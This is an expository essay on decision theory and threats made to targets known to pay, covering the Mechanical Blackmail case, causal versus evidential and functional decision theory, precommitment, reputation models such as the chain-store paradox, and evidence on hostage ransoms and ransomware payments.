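# Should you give in to a threat you received because you are known to give in?

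## What does it mean to be threatened because you are known to pay?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. One of its standing puzzles is about threats that people make only because they expect their victims to give in. Once such a threat has arrived, giving in is usually better for the victim than refusing. Yet a victim known for refusing would probably never have been threatened. The puzzle is whether this gives someone who has already been threatened any reason to refuse. Philosophers have answered both ways because they disagree about whether to judge the rationality of a choice by the single act or by the agent and the rules the agent lives by.

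*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a simple version of the case, called the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that, once started, sends the target a blackmail letter and then publishes the information unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She wants the $1,000 but does not want to expose herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are always correct. The target has now received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

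In general terms the blackmailer is a threatener, who demands payment under threat of harm, and the person with the letter is the target. A payer is a target disposed to pay when threatened, and a refuser is a target disposed to refuse. Three outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | $0 | $0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Threat, and the target refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

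The payoffs in the threatener's column show why she is cautious. If p is the probability that the target pays, her expected gain from starting the program is 1,000p − 1,000,000(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only when p is above roughly 99.9%. She is therefore a conditional threatener, one who makes the threat only if she expects the target to pay. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an earlier version of the case with less extreme stakes. A researcher who can unleash a computer virus on the markets where a wealthy artificial agent trades demands $100 million, and the virus would cost each side at least $150 million. A researcher who cared only about expected money might go ahead if the chance of payment were much above 60%. The researcher in the paper is also very risk averse, and so would need a higher chance of payment.

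The puzzle can arise between two people, without software or perfect foresight. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If she demands hush money and he exposes her instead of paying, his secret and her blackmail both become public, and both of them suffer. Stormy can see that Donald does better to pay, so she has reason to make the demand. She would have no such reason if she knew he would expose her however much it hurt him. To predict that he will pay, she only needs to believe that he will do what is best for himself.

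Only some demands backed by an "or else" work like this. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who wrote about such cases from the 1980s on, distinguished threats from warnings by who loses if the speaker follows through. Suppose someone says she will do X unless the target does Y. This is a threat if her doing X would be worse for both of them, and a warning if it would be worse for the target but not for her.

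Parfit's distinction between threats and warnings differs slightly from ordinary usage. If a journalist can sell Donald's secret to a newspaper for $500 and offers to keep it quiet for $1,000, most people would call that a threat. By Parfit's definition it is a warning, because the journalist loses nothing by publishing. A reputation for refusing would only spare Donald the offer, and the secret would still be published. Stormy, however, has something to lose if Donald refuses, which gives her a reason not to threaten someone known to refuse. Some people will threaten him anyway, out of spite or carelessness or because they threaten everyone, and a reputation for refusing gives no protection against them.

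### Act, disposition and policy

The question of whether the target should give in is ambiguous. It might be a question about the act. The program is running, and the target will lose $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing. Paying is better by $999,000, regardless of what would have happened to some other sort of target. Schwarz makes this point about his own case: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

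The question might be about the target's disposition, meaning a standing tendency to respond to threats in a certain way, which others may be able to detect. A payer gets a letter and loses $1,000, which a refuser avoids by never getting one. The refuser's disposition is therefore better by $1,000, but only if the threatener detects it. If the threatener mistakes a refuser for a payer, the refuser loses $1,000,000, and a payer who passes for a refuser loses nothing.

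Or the question might be about policy. A policy is a rule fixing what the agent does in each situation it might face, and evaluating it means evaluating the whole rule, including its instructions for situations that may never come about. Soares and Fallenstein compare "always pay" with "never pay" in this way, regardless of whether the agent has yet seen a demand. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe the same standpoint as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, perhaps merely hypothetical, time before it faced the problem. In the Mechanical Blackmail, the answer is "never pay". This policy costs nothing, because the threatener foresees it and leaves the target alone, whereas "always pay" costs $1,000.

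Refusal is both the best disposition and the best policy here, but dispositions and policies differ in a way that matters a good deal to a target already known to pay. A disposition is a fact about a particular agent. It has causes, can take time and effort to acquire, and can fade. A policy is only a rule, and we can ask which rule is best for an agent who has never followed it. A payer who has received the letter cannot change the fact that he was disposed to pay when the threatener decided to send it. But if being rational means acting on the best policy, he may still be making a mistake by paying.

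The target prefers more money to less both before and after the threat arrives, yet the sensible choice can differ between the two times. One sign of this is the value of a precommitment, a step taken before the threat that fixes or forces the later response. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that agents who would pay on receiving the letter would also pay beforehand for the chance to bind themselves to refuse. At these stakes, any price under $1,000 would be worth paying, provided the threatener learned of the commitment before deciding whether to make the threat. So the same person could sensibly buy a device on Monday that prevents payment or, having neglected to buy it, sensibly wish to pay on Tuesday.

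Parfit (2001) argues in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that in cases of this kind, nobody can both have the dispositions that are best for them and always do what is best for them. Someone who pays whenever paying is better for them lacks a refuser's disposition, and someone who has that disposition will refuse even when refusing is worse for them. Parfit thought it could be rational to acquire such a disposition but irrational to act on it. The philosopher David Gauthier agreed that the disposition could be worth having, but held that an act is rational if the disposition behind it is.

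### Decisions that others have already predicted

All of these comparisons depend on the threatener's forecast. Decision theorists call her a predictor, a party who forecasts someone's response, perfectly or with some error, before acting. The standard model of choice when there is a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

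Two theories recommend opposite choices. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, given what it now knows. Taking the second box cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and it adds $1,000 either way, so a follower of CDT takes both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn it had performed. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 given that one takes only the opaque box and $11,000 given that one takes both, so a follower of EDT takes only the opaque box. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who is right only 75% of the time, and taking one box still has the higher expected payoff on this calculation, $750,000 against $251,000.

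Most decision theorists favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while philosophers as a whole are more divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 39% of the philosophers surveyed favoured two boxes and 31% one, compared with 73% and 21% among 48 decision theorists. Some people dismiss the problem as science fiction, but Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a moderately accurate predictor could exist today, using only statistical patterns in how people choose, and that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes.

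The distinction between acts and dispositions also applies to Newcomb's problem. A defender of CDT can grant that one-boxers leave richer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, such a defender may hold that it is rational for someone who expects to face the problem to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but still irrational to take one box.

The threatener's decision to start the program corresponds to the predictor's decision to leave the opaque box empty. Both decisions matter greatly to the agent, and both are made before the agent chooses, based on a forecast of that choice. But the target of the Mechanical Blackmail has read the letter, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem cannot see into the opaque box. This difference affects EDT more than CDT. Taking one box is good news because it is evidence about the contents of the opaque box, which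 the agent does not yet know. Refusing to pay cannot bring similar good news, because the target already knows that the threat has come and has only to learn whether the loss will be $1,000 or $1,000,000. So followers of EDT and CDT choose differently in Newcomb's problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares have both pay in the Mechanical Blackmail. They offer functional decision theory (FDT), whose followers refuse, as the alternative.

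### What the case leaves out

People who refuse real blackmailers often have perfectly ordinary reasons for it, and the puzzle becomes sharp only when those reasons are gone.

A threat may be a bluff. If carrying it out would hurt the threatener, she has good reason to drop it once the target refuses, so the target may do well to refuse. When the demand is $1,000 and the threatened loss is $1,000,000, refusing costs less in expectation if the chance of the harm following is below one in a thousand. The Mechanical Blackmail case rules out a bluff because a program that the threatener cannot stop is certain to cause the loss if the target refuses.

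They may also be thinking of future threats. A target who expects more demands might refuse in order to deter them. This would not be worthwhile at these stakes, because one refusal would have to prevent about a thousand later demands of $1,000 to make up for the harm, but it easily could be if the harm were smaller. Schwarz therefore stipulates that the target is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers. Nobody else is watching either, which rules out refusing in order to protect others. A parent who defies a kidnapper to protect other people's children is acting for the sake of consequences that any theory would count.

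Neal imposes a parallel condition on Newcomb's problem. The participants have no motive to influence later predictions about them or to affect what other participants receive, and they do not care how rich the predictor is. Applied to threats, the last clause rules out any satisfaction from seeing a blackmailer go unpaid. The dollar figures must reflect everything the target cares about, including pride and anger. If Donald really preferred ruin to giving in, his decision would be easy, and CDT would recommend refusing.

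Perfect prediction makes the case awkward. A threatener who never errs sends letters only to people who will pay, so a target who receives a letter and considers refusing is considering something that, by stipulation, will not happen. Schwarz avoids this by making the blackmailer extremely reliable but not infallible. A committed refuser can then receive the letter by mistake, and will have to decide whether to lose $1,000,000 over a demand that the blackmailer would not have made had she judged her target correctly.

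## Why does causal decision theory tell the target to pay?

CDT evaluates each act by what it would cause, holding fixed whatever the agent cannot affect. By the time the target of the Mechanical Blackmail has the letter, the program is already running, and he cannot change that. He loses $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he refuses, so CDT recommends paying.

Causal decision theory would tell the target to pay even if he had not seen the letter. Suppose he is about to board a long flight and must instruct his bank either to pay any demand or to pay none. He thinks there is a probability q that the program is already running, and his instruction cannot change q. The expected cost is $1,000q if he tells the bank to pay and $1,000,000q if he tells it to refuse, so paying is better for every q above zero.

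EDT instead recommends that the traveller leave an instruction to refuse. The blackmailer's predictions are always correct, so that instruction would be evidence that she never started the program. His expected loss is zero if he leaves it and $1,000 if he leaves an instruction to pay. Once he has read the letter, he knows that the program is running, so EDT makes the same comparison as CDT and recommends paying. Yudkowsky and Soares find that the two theories also agree in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. On either theory, an agent who can see the $1,000,000 expects $1,001,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking one.

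CDT recommends giving in to a demand only when doing so causes a better outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a letter from an honest predictor who has found out whether the target's house has termites, which would cost the target $1,000,000. The predictor asks for $1,000 and sends the letter only if either the house is sound and the target will pay, or the house has termites and the target will refuse. EDT recommends paying, because paying would be proof that the house is sound. CDT recommends refusing, because paying would not change whether the house has termites. In the Mechanical Blackmail, CDT recommends paying because the payment stops the program.

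### Reasoning back from the last move

Game theorists reach the same result by backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move back to its first. In the Mechanical Blackmail, the threatener decides whether to start the program and, if she does, the target decides whether to pay. At the last move, the target would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so he pays. The threatener can work this out, so she threatens him to gain $1,000 rather than leave him alone and gain nothing.

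The game has another equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither party would gain by changing alone. If the target is going to refuse, the threatener does best not to threaten him, and if she isn't going to threaten him, he loses nothing by planning to refuse. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because he would not carry out his plan if she did threaten him. His plan is in effect a threat of his own, to let both of them be ruined, and she has no reason to believe it.

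Threateners have the same trouble being believed. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observes that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener. The unstoppable program solves this problem for the blackmailer by leaving her no third move at which she could back down. Ellsberg lists binding oneself irrevocably among the techniques for making a threat credible, along with putting up a forfeit and appearing irrational. Because the blackmailer has bound herself this way and the target has made no such commitment, he pays.

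### Worse off for being rational

A causal theorist has to admit that a rational target does badly in this game. The usual explanation is that some situations reward irrationality, which Schwarz describes as standard lore among decision theorists. *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out the two-boxers' version, in which one-boxers end up richer because the predictor offers better options to people who will choose irrationally. Two-boxers choose well from the poorer options they are given. Similarly, a payer who receives the letter picks the smaller of two losses, while a refuser does well only because he never has to choose.

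On this view, a trait is not rational just because it brings rewards. Carlsmith imagines a powerful being who gives millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. Acquiring the belief might be worth it, but the belief would still be false.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a predictor who rewards people for a particular way of reasoning, such as always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet, is different from one who responds only to what she expects them to do. The blackmailer is the second kind and does not care how the target reaches his decision. They add that calling the successful choice irrational assumes what the two sides are arguing about. This second point seems right, so the diagnosis gives no independent reason to think that paying is rational. It explains only how CDT could be correct even though its followers lose money to blackmailers. To argue that paying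 is rational, the causal theorist has to go back to the comparison between $1,000 and $1,000,000.

### Arranging not to pay

CDT recommends paying once the letter has come, but it also recommends making payment impossible beforehand if the threatener will notice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* explains that CDT counts only the effects that follow from the moment of choice, so it can recommend both to an agent whose preferences never change. A choice made before the threat can affect whether the threatener makes it, but a choice made after the letter arrives can't.

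Resolving to refuse is not enough for a follower of CDT. When the letter came, he would reconsider, see that paying was better, and pay. The threatener could also foresee this. The target needs something that either removes the later choice or changes its payoffs.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz says that someone who binds himself removes his later choice, turning his future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that ideally rational agents would have this ability. A causal theorist can accept that such an agent would bind himself to refuse and would then refuse, but the refusal would not be a decision. Carlsmith points out, in answer to a reader, that people often don't think of commitments this way, since keeping a promise is still a choice. If the choice remains open, a follower of CDT will keep the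 commitment only when breaking it would be bad enough for him.

*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), shows how someone might create such a cost. In its example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The target of the Mechanical Blackmail could make a similar bet that he will never pay a blackmailer. The forfeit would have to exceed $999,000, the amount he saves by paying instead of refusing. If the bet deterred the threatener, the target would never have to hand over the forfeit.

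Schelling also notes that such bets have a weakness, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The target could do the same after receiving a threat. The third party would collect nothing if the target refused to pay the blackmailer, so he would have reason to accept a small fee. A threatener who expected this would make the threat anyway. The commitment must also be clear to the other side. Otherwise, Schelling says, it is a needless surrender of flexibility.

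A commitment can work even after a threat has been made, provided the threatener can still respond to it. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), inspired by Schelling, a robber tells a man to open his safe or see his children shot one by one. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that neither threats nor torture can sway him, and the robber can only flee. The drug works because the robber can see its effect and has not yet decided what to do. For someone who has received the Mechanical Blackmail letter, the same drug would be a disaster, because only the target can stop the program.

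These targets all face a particular threat or can see one coming. Someone who knows of no threat might still consider binding himself to refuse threats in general. Schwarz is sceptical about the equivalent precaution for Newcomb's problem. He imagines a demon who puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people who would take both boxes in the original problem, and nothing for people who would take one. Everyone does best to take both boxes in the demon's game, but doing so gives $1,001,000 to people who would take both in the original problem and $1,000 to people who would take one. Schwarz argues that nobody can say which disposition is better without knowing which situation is more likely.

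With threats, the answer depends on how many of the threateners one might meet are conditional and would know about the binding.

### The vengeful causal agent

A target can also become someone who prefers to refuse. Schwarz suggests that Donald might become so proud that he would rather take Stormy down with him than submit. CDT would then recommend exposing her, and if Stormy knew this, she would leave him alone. Donald would not need a third party to hold a bet and would never have to act irrationally. In the Mechanical Blackmail, the target would have to value not submitting at more than $999,000.

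Schwarz uses this possibility to answer an argument from evolution. Situations structured like blackmail have arguably been common in human history, so one might expect evolution to have favoured refusing to pay, the supposedly irrational choice. Schwarz replies that evolution could have produced the same behaviour by shaping what people care about. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a follower of CDT who cares what happens to others. He grants that followers of FDT would seldom be blackmailed, but says the same of followers of CDT "with a vengeful streak."

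This is a plausible account of why many people refuse, and it means that refusals in real life are weak evidence against CDT. But it does not settle the original puzzle, because a target who has the letter and cares only about the money cannot justify refusing by pointing out that a prouder person would refuse. CDT can recommend that he become prouder before any threat arrives, if he can and if others will notice. Even then, a threatener might misjudge him and threaten him anyway. He would then choose ruin and prefer it to paying, but by his earlier standards he would have lost $1,000,000.

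### Rewriting oneself too late

We can state the timing of such changes exactly when the agent is software. In the computer virus case, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher predicts the trading agent's behaviour by studying its source code. Once the researcher has deployed the virus, CDT tells the agent to pay the $100 million to avoid losing at least $150 million. But if the agent learns that the researcher is about to take its code, CDT tells it to rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher will then read the new code, predict a refusal and not deploy the virus.

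In a variant called Retro Blackmail, the researcher works from the agent's original code, and the agent has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher knows about this chance. Predicting the agent's behaviour therefore means working out from the old code whether the agent will rewrite itself, as well as whether it will pay. Suppose the agent is considering a patch that would guarantee refusal. Taking the harm from the virus as exactly $150 million, its possible results are:

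| Agent's choice | Researcher predicts refusal | Researcher predicts payment |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the patch | $0 | −$150 million |
| Stay unpatched | $0 | −$100 million |

CDT treats the researcher's prediction as fixed, because nothing the agent does now can alter the old code or what the researcher infers from it. The patch gains nothing if the researcher predicts refusal and costs an extra $50 million if the researcher predicts payment, so CDT recommends staying unpatched. The researcher can work this out from the old code, and so deploys the virus and collects $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein add that if the agent is certain the researcher's model of it would reject the patch, it might pay as much as $49 million to avoid being patched. With the ransom, that comes to $149 million, which is still less than the damage from the virus.

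CDT does recommend some self-rewriting. At any given time, it advises an agent to become one that will always act as CDT would have recommended at that time. An agent that does this can handle every such problem that begins after the change, including Counterfactual Blackmail if it rewrites itself before the researcher takes the code. But it still regards predictions based on older versions of itself as outside its influence, so it pays in Retro Blackmail. Rewriting itself before the theft does not help if the researcher steals the original version. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay notes that people call the rewritten theory "Son-of-CDT", and that it still ignores correlations older than the rewriting.

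CDT rejects the patch only because the researcher relies on the old code. If the researcher could inspect the agent after the change, the patch would help deter the researcher, and CDT would recommend it for the same reason it recommends Schelling's bet. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should adopt the patch anyway. The researcher's model is a copy of the agent facing the same choice, so if the agent adopts the patch, the model will too, and the researcher will foresee a refusal. A causal theorist replies that the agent's choice has no effect on the model's.

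People can face a version of the same problem. A threatener may choose a target because he paid years ago, without checking whether he has changed. If he has since become a refuser without her knowing, she will threaten him anyway, and he will lose more than if he had stayed a payer. CDT recommends becoming a refuser only if she will learn of the change before she decides whether to threaten him.

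## Does refusing protect a target with a record of paying?

A target who has paid before can expect more demands, which may give a follower of CDT a reason to refuse the next one. Refusing cannot undo a threat that has already arrived, but it can make later threateners less confident that he will pay. Under CDT, both that effect and the immediate harm count, so he should refuse only if he expects it to prevent enough later threats to make up for what he suffers now.

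### When a refusal pays for itself

Suppose someone demands $10,000 from a target with a record of paying and threatens a harm that would cost him $50,000. If he keeps paying, he expects ten more demands of the same size. If he refuses and the threat is carried out, he loses $40,000 more today than if he had paid. Each later demand his refusal prevents saves him $10,000, so he comes out ahead if it prevents more than four of the ten. In general, for a demand of d and a harm of h, one refusal has to prevent more than (h − d)/d later demands to leave him better off.

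This assumes that he pays whenever a later threat does come, and people would soon notice that his refusal was an exception. To keep up a reputation for refusing, he may have to refuse every time. His total loss then depends heavily on how many of the ten threats still come:

| Later threats that still come | He refuses today and pays afterwards | He refuses every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
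| 1 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| 5 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| 10 | $150,000 | $550,000 |

Someone who refuses every time therefore has to prevent at least nine of the ten threats to lose less than the $110,000 that a payer loses. A longer future helps him, but however many threats lie ahead, he does better than a payer only if fewer than one in five still come, because each refusal costs him five times as much as a payment.

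A record of paying makes it harder to deter threats by refusing, since a single refusal may not change a threatener's mind. Suppose the next threatener treats the share of past demands the target paid as the chance that he will pay again. If carrying out the threat would cost her $10,000, as much as she hopes to gain, she makes the threat whenever that share is above half. A target who has paid nine times would have to refuse nine times to bring it down to half. Those refusals would cost him $360,000 more than paying, and he would have to avoid more than 36 later demands to come out ahead. But if carrying out the threat would cost her $190,000, she makes it only when the share is above 95%, and one refusal after nine payments brings it down to 90%. So a record of paying is easiest to overcome when threateners would lose a lot by carrying out their threats. A real threatener would probably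 give more weight to the target's recent choices than this count does.

All of this depends on what other people find out. If Donald quietly pays Stormy, perhaps only she will know that he paid, and the payment will do little harm to his reputation with anyone else. If he exposes her instead, everyone will know that he refused.

### The chain-store paradox

There is a problem with refusing for the sake of reputation, which the German economist Reinhard Selten described in a story about shops. A chain store has branches in a number of towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival does, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. The rival is in the position of a threatener, sharing the market is like paying, and a price war is like refusing. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*,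 give the payoffs in each town as follows, where a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1:

| Outcome | Rival | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | a |
| Rival enters, chain shares the market | b | 0 |
| Rival enters, chain fights | b − 1 | −1 |

With only one town, the chain would share the market, for the same reason that a follower of CDT pays a one-off blackmailer. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* uses the case of 20 towns to show why fighting the first few rivals would not frighten off the rest. In the twentieth town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain shares the market whatever it did before. Everyone knows this, so a fight in the nineteenth town could not deter the last rival, and the chain shares the market there as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights.

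Few people would expect a real chain to behave like this. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) calls the conflict between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning disturbing, and suggests that explaining how people act requires a theory of limited rationality.

The argument works only if everyone can foresee a last round. If the series of threats has no end, the reasoning has no last round to start from, and a reputation for refusing can sustain itself. But so can many other patterns of behaviour, including one in which the target always pays.

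It also assumes that everyone is certain how everyone else will reason. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argues that a player should instead treat such a game as a one-person decision problem, giving a probability to every choice that others might make later. This suits CDT well, because a target who thinks his refusal has a good chance of impressing the next threatener can include that chance in his calculation, even if a perfect reasoner would not be impressed.

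### A small chance of a stubborn target

Kreps and Wilson restored the value of reputation by changing one assumption. In their model, the chain's rivals think it most likely has the payoffs above, but see a small chance that it is "strong", meaning that it does better by fighting than by sharing the market. Similarly, a threatener thinks the target probably cares only about money, but might be like the proud version of Donald, who would rather be ruined than submit. Threateners revise their opinion of the target as they watch what he does, so a target who cares only about money has a reason to imitate a proud one.

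Kreps and Wilson work through a case in which the target has a 10% chance of being proud and a threatener would gain as much from a payment as she would lose from a refusal. She therefore makes the threat only if she thinks the target is more likely to pay than refuse. If hers is the last threat, an ordinary target will pay, so she is deterred only if the chance that he is proud is above 50%. With two threats left, an ordinary target may refuse to protect his reputation, so a 25% chance that he is proud is enough to deter her. The chance needed to deter her falls to 12.5% with three threats left and 6.25% with four.

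Since threateners think there is a 10% chance that the target is proud, they all leave him alone until only three of them remain, so in a series of a hundred the first 97 make no threat. The 98th threatens him. She expects a proud target to always refuse and an ordinary one to refuse a third of the time, so she puts the overall chance of refusal at 40%. If he refuses, the next threatener raises her estimate that he is proud from 10% to 25% and may leave him alone.

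Milgrom and Roberts (1982) covered the same issues in a companion paper, with more detail about how firms operate. In their account too, a firm accepts losses from fighting one competitor because the resulting reputation discourages others.

Kreps and Wilson assume that a is greater than 1, which means that the chain gains more from keeping one rival out than it loses in one price war. The same would be true for a target of blackmail only if the harm were less than twice the demand. In the earlier example, the harm is five times the demand, so the target needs more than four deterred threats to make up for one refusal. He would stop defending his reputation sooner than the chain would, with more threats still to come.

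The model also implies that a target who has already paid can't restore his reputation by refusing later. A strong player never gives in, so threateners treat a single payment as proof that the target is weak. Kreps and Wilson admit that this assumption about how people interpret unexpected behaviour is somewhat arbitrary, and that others would work. But a payment has to seriously damage the target's reputation, or he would have no reason to avoid paying.

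This harsh result depends on the target's character staying the same throughout the game. If threateners know that he was weak last year and that people like him never change, they will see a refusal this year as a bluff. A real target might be able to point to a change, such as new management or a law against paying. For someone with a record of paying, a visible change like this could offer more protection than an unexplained refusal.

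A threatener who repeatedly threatens the same target also has a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, which covers this case, both sides may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give up first.

### Ransoms for hostages

Governments seem well placed to benefit from a reputation for refusing, because they face a series of kidnappings with no known end and newspapers report how they respond. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces the American policy to March 1973, when the terrorist group Black September seized two American diplomats in Sudan and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's killer. President Nixon said publicly that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the kidnappers murdered the diplomats. Refusing concessions to terrorists has been official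 policy ever since.

A government that promises never to make a deal has trouble getting kidnappers to believe it, because it may badly want a deal once they have a hostage. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get Americans out of Lebanon. Kidnappers who want money also may not care who provides it, and families and employers have paid ransoms without the government stopping them. Other governments have also made concessions to free Americans.

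Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, provide the main statistical evidence that giving in leads to more kidnappings. They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms. Their model estimates how the average rate of kidnappings responds when kidnappers win concessions, while allowing that rate to shift at particular dates. Kidnappers' successes encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and between 26% and 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

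Jenkins is more doubtful that refusing deters anyone. In the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of attacks, he counts 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, at least 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s, with no clear pattern that the American policy of refusing to pay would explain. The average is only about eight a year, which makes any effect hard to detect. Britain, which also refuses to pay, had the second most kidnappings, with 149. France had 143 and Germany had 108, although people presume that their governments pay.

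We can't tell from these totals whether refusing to pay protects a country's citizens, because they don't account for how many people from each country were living or travelling in dangerous places. Americans may be the most frequent victims because so many of them are abroad, or because kidnappers want the publicity. There might have been many more American hostages if the government had paid.

Two other studies support Jenkins's view of who gets kidnapped. He reports that a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center found little sign that jihadist groups choose victims by nationality. The groups seem to take whoever is available. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, which covers 1,185 Western hostages between 2001 and 2016, also finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens kidnappers take.

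The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Brandt and colleagues ask whether kidnappings increase after kidnappers succeed, while the other studies compare countries with different policies. If kidnappers cannot tell a French aid worker from an American one until they have captured them, a French ransom might encourage them to kidnap more Westerners of every nationality. Loertscher and Milton allow for this possibility. One country's refusal would then do little to protect its own citizens as long as others pay. But this cannot explain the whole disagreement, since Brandt and colleagues conclude that refusing did protect British and American citizens from an increase in kidnappings.

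Their study has weaknesses too. None of the countries refuses or pays consistently. According to Jenkins's summary of their figures, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of American cases from 2001 to 2013 and in 23.8% of cases involving the ten countries that reportedly pay. Geography may also explain part of the difference in kidnappings, because some al-Qaeda kidnappers operated in former French colonies in North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find. And even if ransoms cause more kidnappings, reputation may not be the reason. Ransoms pay for weapons and recruits, so a group that collects one can afford to kidnap more people even if it learns nothing about who is likely to pay.

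Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents it, though he admits this judgment is tentative. His best examples come from South America. In September 1969 Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. Kidnappers then got 40 prisoners freed for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom they seized that December. In Argentina the government refused concessions, so kidnappers turned to company executives, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. But Uruguay also refused, and kidnappings continued there. Kidnappings declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s, and Jenkins attributes this mainly to the governments destroying the kidnapping groups, often by brutal methods.

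Refusing to pay also endangers the people who are taken anyway. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western hostages. New America reports that 81% of hostages from the European Union went free, compared with 25% of Americans and 33% of Britons. Jenkins suspects that hatred of the United States explains some of the difference, so refusing to pay is probably not the only reason.

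As a rough exercise, suppose that payment policy were the only reason for the difference in death rates, and that a government cared only about how many of its own citizens died. Paying would then lead to more deaths than refusing only if it made kidnappings nearly four times as common. The highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues is an increase of 87%, which is less than double. This calculation almost certainly makes refusing look worse than it is, because it attributes the whole difference to policy and ignores what terrorists do with the money. But it shows that a government could deter many kidnappings by refusing and still lose more of its citizens than if it paid.

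### Ransomware and bans on paying

Ransomware is malicious software that criminals use to lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. Refusing to pay might work better against ransomware than against terrorist kidnappings, because ransomware attacks are far more common and most of the attackers want money.

The best official American figures on ransomware payments are in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), by the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN. It draws on the reports of suspicious transactions that banks and other financial firms must file. Total payments fell by a third, from a record of about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, but the number of incidents hardly changed, going from 1,512 to 1,476.

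Refusing may still have an effect. The fall in payments followed police operations against two of the largest ransomware gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024, and a single year may be too short for attackers to adjust. Only 176 of the 7,395 reports concern victims who did not pay, since an organisation that refuses has no payment for its bank to report. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether organisations that refuse suffer fewer attacks afterwards. FinCEN does report that some attackers reopened negotiations after being paid, often with higher demands, which suggests that paying can be expensive even when dealing with a single attacker.

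Much of the benefit of refusing goes to other people. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) explains that when fewer victims pay, the most profitable ransom is lower and the criminals earn less. A victim who refuses bears all the harm but shares this gain with every other potential victim. If attackers choose their victims roughly at random, refusing may give him almost no protection. A follower of CDT who cares only about his own losses would then pay, even though everyone might be better off if nobody paid.

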